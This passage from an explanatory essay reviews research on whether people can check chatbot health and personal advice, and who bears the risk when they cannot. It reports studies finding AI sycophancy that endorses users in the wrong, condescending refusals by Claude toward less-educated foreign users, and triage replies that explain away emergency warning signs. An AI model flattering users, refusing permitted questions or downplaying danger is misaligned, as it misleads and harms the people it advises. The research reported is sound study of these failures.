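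Participants' choice of a course of action is a weaker test of whether they can recognise good advice, because the models' own advice on it was often wrong. Working alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. They nearly always named a relevant condition, though, when given the whole scenario.

### Where the right answers went

Some of the loss happened during the conversations. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of them, 26 percentage points below the rate at which the models identified one alone. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers.

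The first loss came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked about these details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

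The models also gave very different advice in response to similar messages. Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to rest in a dark room and the second, who had also mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, to go to an emergency department. Bean told The New York Times that very small changes in wording make very big differences (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

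Sudden onset is a real warning sign, but the GPT-4o reply that sent the second participant to hospital also listed the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, both of which the first participant had reported. Each participant saw only one reply, so neither could have noticed the inconsistency.

The second loss is closer to Goldman's problem, because the right answer was on the screen and the user had to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the list. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points. This comparison is rough, because some participants may have listed conditions that the model never mentioned.

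When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to have treated the model like a person. One of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another participant used a much better method, apparently holding back some symptoms and later using them to test the conditions the model suggested. If a model suggests gallstones and lists a symptom that the user has but never mentioned, the user has seen a small prediction come true.

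Some participants also noticed when a model had misunderstood them and steered it back to a correct answer. But the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though it had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing what to do.

The participants were paid £2.25 to role-play. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully because they had felt it, not just read about it, or might be too frightened to think clearly. Real patients also don't need to name a condition to get the right care. The trial is therefore better for comparing chatbots with other sources than for estimating how often patients make mistakes.

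### Trials with newer models

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios by themselves, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would too. For some conditions, the three tested models scored above 80% on medical exam questions, yet fewer than 20% of participants in the trial gave the right answer.

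Simulated participants didn't predict the result either. When GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the same three models, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did well on different scenarios than people did.

More recent trials have mostly addressed different questions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot in Google's health app that helps people prepare for appointments. Every group used a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether people would have done better with a search engine.

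*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot designed to ask for missing details while it answers, which addresses one of the failures in the Oxford trial. In a test with 130 people in the US, users found it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot and better at tailoring its replies to them. But these ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right, since people may also rate flattery highly.

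People with some training seem to get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those using a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students already knew enough to describe a case and weigh the suggestions. But training isn't always enough. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists and other doctors with AI help did worse than the AI alone.

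Replies from newer models still often omit requests for needed information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' messages one at a time and classified the next step each reply recommended. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies recommended it, even when the prompt told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

The other replies often gave advice too early or mixed several kinds of advice. Given only the message "I feel dizzy", ChatGPT-5.5 advised the user to sit down and sip water, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through common causes and finally asked some questions. Every part could be useful, but a dizzy person has to work out which to act on.

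### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged urgency. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. For each of the resulting 960 messages, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

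ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors did in 51.6% of clear emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely have monitored at home. Most of these recommendations were for a routine appointment, and none were for a visit to an emergency department.

The first figure comes from 64 replies about just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood), so it doesn't show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies. It missed 33 of the 64, and 28 of those misses were about asthma. In another test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it missed none of 128. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies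 but does worse when the danger depends on how the condition is developing.

A patient would have had trouble spotting the asthma errors from the explanations. ChatGPT Health correctly identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough. It then added that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. An emergency doctor would recognise this as explaining away a warning, but a patient could see it as careful and expert because it mentions the worrying result and gives a reason not to worry.

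Experience with the service could also mislead users. In one scenario, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. A user who had seen the banner would have had no reason to expect that adding the results would make it disappear.

OpenAI told the medical magazine Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The researchers had made the chatbot answer by picking a letter and had not let it ask questions. They argued that results would probably be worse in real use, because patients leave out information.

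Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six other models to test how much the format mattered. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt. The rate was 50% when the message was written like a patient's and the models could answer freely, and 21% when they received the same message but had to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had missed one of these four basic versions, so much of its 51.6% came from the variations that Ramaswamy and colleagues added.

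The 50% figure also needs careful interpretation. In every one of those replies, the model told the patient to get help the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no closer option. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report. That may be sensible in a conversation, but it leaves part of the decision to the user, who may have to judge, for example, whether their breathing has got worse and they should go to hospital.

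Other tests of recent models have found lower rates. The 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, in high-risk respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The tests used different cases and scoring rules, and each used written cases instead of real patients, so the rates don't measure how safe a chatbot is in use.

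Exaggerated urgency also makes a chatbot harder to judge. Of the 786 mistakes that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded, 763 overstated the urgency. A user whom a chatbot has repeatedly sent to the doctor unnecessarily may reasonably start to discount its warnings, including correct ones. Hua and colleagues point to a similar problem in hospitals, where staff who hear many unnecessary alarms begin to ignore them.

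### When the adviser agrees with the user

Doctors can agree on answers to medical scenarios, but people also ask chatbots whether they treated a friend unfairly or should apologise to a partner. For these questions, the chatbot often has only the user's account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and then how this endorsement affected people.

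On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all the chosen posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

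A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the gap is 49 percentage points, which is larger than a 49% relative increase.

Two details of the method could make the models look more sycophantic than they are. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose them, although they report similar results with other human baselines. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, the rates leave out the majority of replies, which neither endorsed nor criticised the action. A typical model took a clear position on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set.

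The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Afterwards they used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

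| Change with the sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute (two experiments) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 and +1.53 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller in the real conflicts, where participants already had views, but one conversation still produced them. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

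Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. Those who thought the model was objective were also influenced more. Goldman advised novices to look for bias in an expert, but these participants mistook bias in their own favour for objectivity.

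When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than when they were told a person had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written may therefore make users more sceptical in general without helping them resist a particular piece of flattery.

The experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed the user with one that disapproved. They had no neutral group, because pilot participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much the endorsement raised people's confidence from how much the criticism lowered it. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because the human consensus in those was that the user was at fault.

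Surprise is one of the main reasons people check an answer, and sycophancy also removes that reason. In a hypothetical case, a user is wrong about 30 questions and looks something up only when the chatbot disagrees. A chatbot that corrects 24 of those mistakes prompts 24 useful checks, while a sycophantic one that corrects only 6 prompts 6 and leaves the user more certain of something false on the other 24 questions. This can happen even to careful users, because checking what seems doubtful is a sensible use of limited time, and a sycophantic chatbot makes their mistakes seem less doubtful.

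Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user can recover some of that view by describing the dispute as the other person would and asking again. But users are unlikely to try this unless they suspect flattery, and the people who thought the chatbot was objective had no reason to suspect it.

### Whether users look at the sources

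People seldom follow the source links that many assistants now provide, though these should make checking easier. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

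These were searches on all subjects, and most of them probably weren't important enough to check. Someone worried about a medicine might click more often, or ring a pharmacist. The questions that produce a summary may also be easier to answer without opening a page, which would explain part of the drop from 15% to 8%. Still, a provider can't assume users have checked an answer just because it came with a link.

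Many people also believe that they can recognise false information unaided. In a May 2026 survey of 2,480 US adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health information at least monthly and 51% among those who used it less often or never. It also varied by age, education and income. Among all respondents, 80% were confident about information from a doctor.

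Using chatbots regularly may make people more confident, or confident people may use them more. KFF suggests that confidence helps explain why few people verify what they read, but it asked only people who get health information from social media about verification. Of those, 36% checked with a doctor or other health professional every time or most of the time, and the figure for chatbot users could be different.

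KFF also didn't test whether the confident respondents could tell true from false. In the Oxford trial, participants were on average more confident when they had judged the urgency correctly, so their confidence was some guide to accuracy. But more than half of the responses from people using a chatbot gave the wrong course of action.

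## Which users bear the most risk

A wrong answer from a chatbot does the most harm to a user who can't spot it, has nobody else to ask and can't absorb the loss. Researchers often assume that the same people face all three problems. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, warn that models may spread misinformation to those "least able to identify it".

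The burden can be unequal in four ways. Some users may get worse answers. Some have a higher verification cost, so they catch fewer mistakes. Some have fewer alternatives to the chatbot, and some lose more when they act on the same mistake. Three of these multiply together:

expected loss per question = chance of a wrong answer × chance of missing the error × cost of acting on it

Suppose one user gets wrong answers 10% of the time, catches 80% of them and loses 1 unit on each one they miss. Another gets wrong answers 12% of the time, catches 40% of them and loses 2 units on each one they miss. The first user's expected loss is 0.02 units per question, and the second's is 0.144, about seven times as much. If both users got wrong answers at the same rate, the second would still lose six times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of accuracy alone could miss most of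 the inequality.

### Worse answers

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answer some people less accurately than others. They placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 about common misconceptions, and SciQ, from which they took 1,000 science exam questions. They also ran each model with no biography for comparison.

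On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The pattern was weaker on SciQ, where Claude did significantly worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small declines could have been chance. Among highly educated users, country of origin made essentially no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

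Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused such users no more often than anyone else. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. Claude correctly answered some of the refused questions for other users, so not all of the refusals can be justified as abstaining from questions it couldn't answer.

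Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but all three models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. The users were also invented. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. Few people give a biography before asking a science question. The test is less artificial than it looks, though, because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have much the same information.

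How people write also reveals something about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested whether less fluent English gets worse replies. They had a model translate real requests written in Chinese into English, each several times at different levels of fluency. The resulting 190,911 versions vary in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling, each on a four-point scale. They gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model rated the replies out of five.

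Requests that scored one point higher on one of these qualities got replies that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the relationship is linear, going from the worst spelling to the best would add at most about 0.4 points. That maximum is more than the 0.21 points that the researchers associate with a model ten times larger. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to answer poorly organised requests with poorly organised replies.

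These results bear only indirectly on advice, because all the requests were for writing tasks such as editing, translation and fiction. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a reply contained a falsehood. The "content" scale also measures how fully the writer develops an idea, and a request with less detail gives any helper less to work with. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies, although better spelling and vocabulary still went with better ones. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of two people who checked 100 replies.

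Many people ask in languages other than English, and they may get less accurate answers. In an early comparison, *Better to Ask in English* (2023), GPT-3.5 contradicted the reference answer to 3 health questions in English, 5 in Spanish, 14 in Chinese and 47 in Hindi. Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5, so these figures no longer describe what users get, but part of the cause remains. Developers still train models on far more text in some languages than in others, and models don't carry everything they learn from one language to another.

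In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 invented facts about the future. After learning the facts in English, the model answered 97% of questions about them correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. When it was taught the facts in each language, its accuracy passed 90% in languages that are common on the web and levelled off at about 80% in rarer ones. Rarity on the web has little to do with the number of speakers. Tamil counts as rare and Italian doesn't, although Tamil has about 20 million more speakers.

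Users who need rarer facts can also get worse answers. The theory of hallucination predicts more errors about facts that appear only once in the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier research, reports that models can do well on standard bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes and lower-court procedures. A tenant facing eviction is more likely to need lower-court procedure than the law tested on the bar exam. In one medical test, open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms.

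Sycophancy may put different users at risk. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026), in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, gave open-weight models false claims in English and several varieties of Spanish and Portuguese, varying whether the user had credentials and whether they wrote in a sophisticated style. Some models deferred more to style than to credentials, so an articulate user with a mistaken belief could get more false agreement from them than someone who expresses the same belief plainly. The rate of false agreement also varied between varieties of the same language, so these results don't support a simple ranking of users by risk.

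There is also no good evidence that flattery misleads only certain people. Cheng and colleagues found that its effects on users' judgement persisted after they controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI. These traits therefore don't explain the average effect, though some groups may still have been more susceptible than others.

### Higher verification cost

A multilingual user can get an accurate answer about the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on topics such as tax, labour protections and unemployment insurance. They gave each prompt to seven models in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies described.

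Their results, averaged over the seven models, were:

| Instruction to the model | English prompt, US rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 75% | 53% |

Without special instructions, most replies in English compared several countries or described general principles, and the models applied US rules mainly when told to give a single answer. Replies to prompts in Chinese brought up China's rules about half the time under all three instructions. Every model showed this pattern, whether its developer was American or Chinese. A Chinese speaker living in Germany who asks in Chinese therefore risks getting advice based on China's rules, even with the default settings.

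A user can check such an answer and still miss the mistake. If the user looks up the rule in Chinese, an official Chinese website may confirm it, because the rule does exist in China. To discover the error, the user has to realise that the answer concerns another country, then find the German rule and read it in German. Someone who has lived in Germany for years may notice at once that the reply names the wrong agency, but a recent arrival may not know which agency to expect.

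Wang and Suresh measured the models' replies and inferred the extra burden on users, but they didn't observe anyone trying to check an answer. Their prompts also gave much less context than most real questions, which may mention a city, a currency or a visa. Users could prevent many of these errors with almost no effort by naming the country, if they know they need to. A clarifying question from the model could also prevent them.

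Gardner's test of election advice came closer to measuring the burden of checking, since it found that few of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to pages in Spanish. But it counted only links, not how long people spent checking or how many mistakes they caught.

Limited time, like limited education or fluency, makes advice harder to check. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies time off for a doctor's appointment. She is probably better able than most people to understand a medical website, but an examination would take hours she doesn't have.

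### Fewer alternatives

The best evidence on why people turn to chatbots for health advice comes from a KFF poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. About a third (32%) had used AI for information about their physical or mental health in the past year. Most of them wanted a quick answer, but some also had trouble getting care. Of all those who had used AI this way, 19% said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for doing so, and 18% said that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

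These reasons were more common among poorer and younger users:

| Users of AI for health information | Cost was a major reason | No provider or appointment was a major reason |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Income below $40,000 | 32% | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 29% | 38% |
| Aged 50 or over | 12% | 6% |

The poll included only 458 people who had used AI for health, so the figures for subgroups are rough. The groups also overlap, because young adults are more likely to have low incomes and no insurance.

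KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, but it found no difference by insurance for physical health. In an earlier Pew survey, reported by Healthcare Dive, 11% of uninsured adults often used AI for health information, compared with 7% of insured adults, and the difference remained after Pew accounted for age and income.

In KFF's poll, 42% of people who asked a chatbot about physical health didn't follow up with a doctor, and 58% of those who asked about mental health didn't follow up with a doctor or mental health professional. Among users under 30, the figure for physical health works out at nearly 60%. Some of these people will have asked questions that didn't need a doctor, such as how much protein is in an egg. KFF didn't ask whether they needed a doctor or whether the chatbot had told them to see one. It published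 the follow-up figures by age but not by income or insurance, so the poll doesn't show whether the people who went without care were the ones who couldn't afford it.

The typical user has other options. About eight in ten adults in the KFF poll had sought health information from a professional in the past year. A June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that college graduates and people with high incomes were more likely than others to use chatbots, both for health and in general. These findings are compatible with those about uninsured people, because Pew counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for health. A graduate who tries one out of curiosity counts as much as someone who relies on it every week.

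In another 2026 poll, a third of uninsured people who got health information from social media told KFF that cost or the lack of a regular provider was a major reason. For them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a stranger's video about the same symptoms. A chatbot that makes far more errors than a doctor could still be more accurate than that video.

### Greater loss from the same error

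Two people can follow the same advice and run different risks. Putting all spare cash towards a debt may be sensible for someone with savings, but it could leave someone without them unable to pay rent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for an unspecified user and then for a particular one.

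People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical skills. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users.

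The direction of this result is unsurprising, because the professionals wrote the profiles with unsafe advice in mind. Its size depends on o3's ratings, which the researchers didn't compare with those of human experts. The profiles also combine low income and illness with poor technical skills, so the experiment can't show which of these raised the risk. It does show that a safety test with an unspecified user can hide large differences between real users.

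Users could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. With more facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores that o3 gave without the profile. The main problem was that the models didn't adapt their advice enough, rather than which facts users chose. When 100 regular users of language models ranked what they would mention, their top five health facts matched the professionals' top five almost exactly.

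### Donated conversations from four countries

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined real users' questions and ChatGPT's answers. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories. A program on each person's own computer removed names and similar details before the upload. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, including 15,555 about health from 754 people.

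The model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated each reply on the scale that Kempermann and colleagues had used, based on how likely and how severe harm would be and whether the reply included adequate safeguards. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella called a conversation high-risk if that score was 3 or below. They then repeated the rating for 5,657 conversations, this time giving the model a profile of the user built from what that person had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations.

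| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, conversations with a profile: rated without it | The same conversations: rated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About one in five health conversations was high-risk, and more than half of the users in every country had at least one. The rate depended mostly on what users asked about. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about a specific condition or its treatment were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information.

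One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 61, ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice, including advice against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. In 56, it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In 32, it reinforced harmful behaviour or dependence on the chatbot, which the researchers attribute mainly to sycophancy. Some conversations fell into more than one category.

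Giving the rating model the user's history raised the share of conversations it rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, while far fewer went from high-risk to safe. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to one user in India, which seemed fine until the rating model was given a history that included surgery on the small intestine. In Brazil, it encouraged someone to become closer to a relative who had abused them as a child. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the user's history usually contained the information needed to avoid the harm.

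The increase may be somewhat overstated, because the instructions for the second rating allowed the model to take off an extra point for highly vulnerable users. But this can't explain the whole change, because the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards had no such rule and all three also moved towards greater risk.

Giving the profile to ChatGPT itself might not solve the problem. A profile could help an assistant notice an old operation, but the experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it could also make the assistant agree with the user more. Kelley and Riedl (2026) report in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence depends on the role the model plays.

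Newer versions of ChatGPT weren't safer on this measure, at least until GPT-5.2. The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in between:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The figures for GPT-5.2 are the least certain, since they rest on only 30 to 282 conversations per country. The earlier increase, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, also appeared among the 240 people who had asked both models health questions, whose high-risk rate rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. The smaller "mini" versions did worse than the full ones. If people who don't pay are more likely to get a mini version, they would get riskier advice, but the study didn't compare paying and non-paying users.

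Longer conversations could explain part of the rise. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with three replies would have about a 9% chance of containing a high-risk one, and a conversation with ten about 26%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations and refuse less often. They adjusted the comparison for topic and country but not for length, and they conclude only that risk didn't fall as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

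The ratings are a model's judgments of risk, and nobody knows whether any of these users came to harm. The researcher who read the high-risk conversations found a fault in every one, but didn't estimate how many dangerous replies the model had missed. The rating scale also treats a recommendation to see a professional as nearly free of risk. That recommendation is less useful to someone who lives hours from a clinic, so the ratings may understate the risk of cautious replies and overstate the risk of practical ones where care is scarce.

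The participants were crowdworkers who had agreed to sell their histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. All the participants used the internet well enough to find paid work online, so they probably aren't the people least able to check an answer. The study also has no comparison group in a rich country, so it can't show that ChatGPT gives riskier advice in Nigeria than in Germany.

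Within the four countries, age and gender made little difference to the first set of ratings, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. Once the rating model had the users' profiles, conversations with users aged 36 or over were about one and a half times as likely to become high-risk as those with users under 26. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think this is because older users had disclosed more illnesses and medicines, not because ChatGPT treated them differently. They didn't compare users by income or education, which would have tested more directly who bears the risk.

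### Whether the burdens fall on the same people

Hallucination and sycophancy may do the most harm to the users least able to check the advice, but researchers have measured only parts of this claim. Some older models gave less accurate answers to invented users with little education. Poorer Americans more often say that they use AI because they can't afford or reach a doctor. A rating model rated the same reply as more dangerous for people with illnesses or debts. We can still only infer that these groups largely overlap, that people in them catch fewer errors than others do, and that they come to more harm as a result.

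The inference is plausible, since low income, poor health and limited education often go together. The part about catching errors has the least support, because none of these studies compared how often people with different levels of education noticed the same wrong answers. Education might even make some users worse at catching errors, if they write persuasively enough to get a chatbot to agree with them and then take the agreement as confirmation.

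Graduates and people with high incomes use language models more, so they may receive more wrong answers in total. This doesn't refute the claim either, because the claim is about how much a user loses from each error, and someone who can ring a doctor the same afternoon will often lose very little.

The more serious objection is that people with few alternatives may also have the most to gain. The two invented users from the start of this section illustrate this. Over 100 questions, the better-placed user gets 90 right answers and loses 2 units to errors. If each right answer is worth 0.1 units more than what this user would otherwise have found, the net gain is 7 units. The other user gets 88 right answers and loses 14.4 units. If this user would otherwise have had no advice, and each right answer is worth 0.5 units, the net gain is about 30 units, which is about four times the first user's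 gain despite about seven times the loss.

The conclusion depends on what the second user would have done without the chatbot. If a right answer is worth only 0.1 units more than the alternative, the gain of 30 becomes a loss of almost 6. Anyone who can open a chatbot can usually open a search engine too, and in the Oxford trial people who used their ordinary sources did at least as well as those with a chatbot. That trial was in the UK, where people often used the National Health Service's website. A Zulu speaker with a question about a rare disease may find no such page, but a model is also likely to do worst on that kind of question.

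## Arguments over who should check the advice

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot tells a customer that they don't need a visa. The airline refuses to let the customer board, and the customer loses a $2,000 trip. The company that trained the model caused the error, in the sense that it built a system that guesses. The agency could have prevented the loss by making the chatbot quote the official visa list, and the customer could have prevented it by reading the embassy's website. A court might find the agency liable. Its insurer would then pay and later raise the agency's premiums, and the agency would pass the increase on to other travellers.

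One party may cause an error, another may be able to prevent it, a third may be legally liable and a fourth may end up paying. People who argue about chatbots often treat these as a single party. Even if a model gets a visa rule wrong, its provider may not be the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, or the one that should pay.

### The cheapest avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to choose between these parties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. According to an encyclopedia article on liability by Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Calabresi thought that tort law should do justice but also keep down the combined cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and legal administration.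 When one party acting alone could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on whichever party could have done so most cheaply, whether that was the injurer, the victim or someone else. Expecting to bear the loss gives that party a reason to prevent the accident.

Users can't negotiate with OpenAI every time they ask about a symptom such as a rash. If bargaining took no time or money, users and providers could agree in advance on who takes which precautions, and the law would matter less.

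If an answer has a 5% chance of causing a $2,000 loss, the expected loss is $100, and a check that catches 90% of errors saves $90 on average. A pharmacist who can check the answer for $5 should do so, but a patient who would have to pay $150 for an appointment should not, because the check would cost $60 more than it saves.

Now suppose the provider can cut the error rate from 5% to 2% by spending another $10 on each answer, perhaps by running the model several times and comparing the results. This saves $60 in expected losses. The table gives the total cost per answer, including precautions and remaining losses.

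| Who takes precautions | Pharmacist (check costs $5) | Patient (check costs $150) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 | $100 |
| User only | $15 | $160 |
| Provider only | $50 | $50 |
| Both | $19 | $164 |

It is cheapest for the pharmacist to check the advice and do without the better model, because checking already catches most of the errors that the provider would pay to remove. The patient is best off if the provider improves the model and nobody checks.

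A provider usually offers both of them the same model. The improvement adds $4 to the total cost of an answer that a user checks for $5, and saves $50 on an answer that nobody checks. If s is the share of answers that go unchecked, the average gain is

50s − 4(1 − s)

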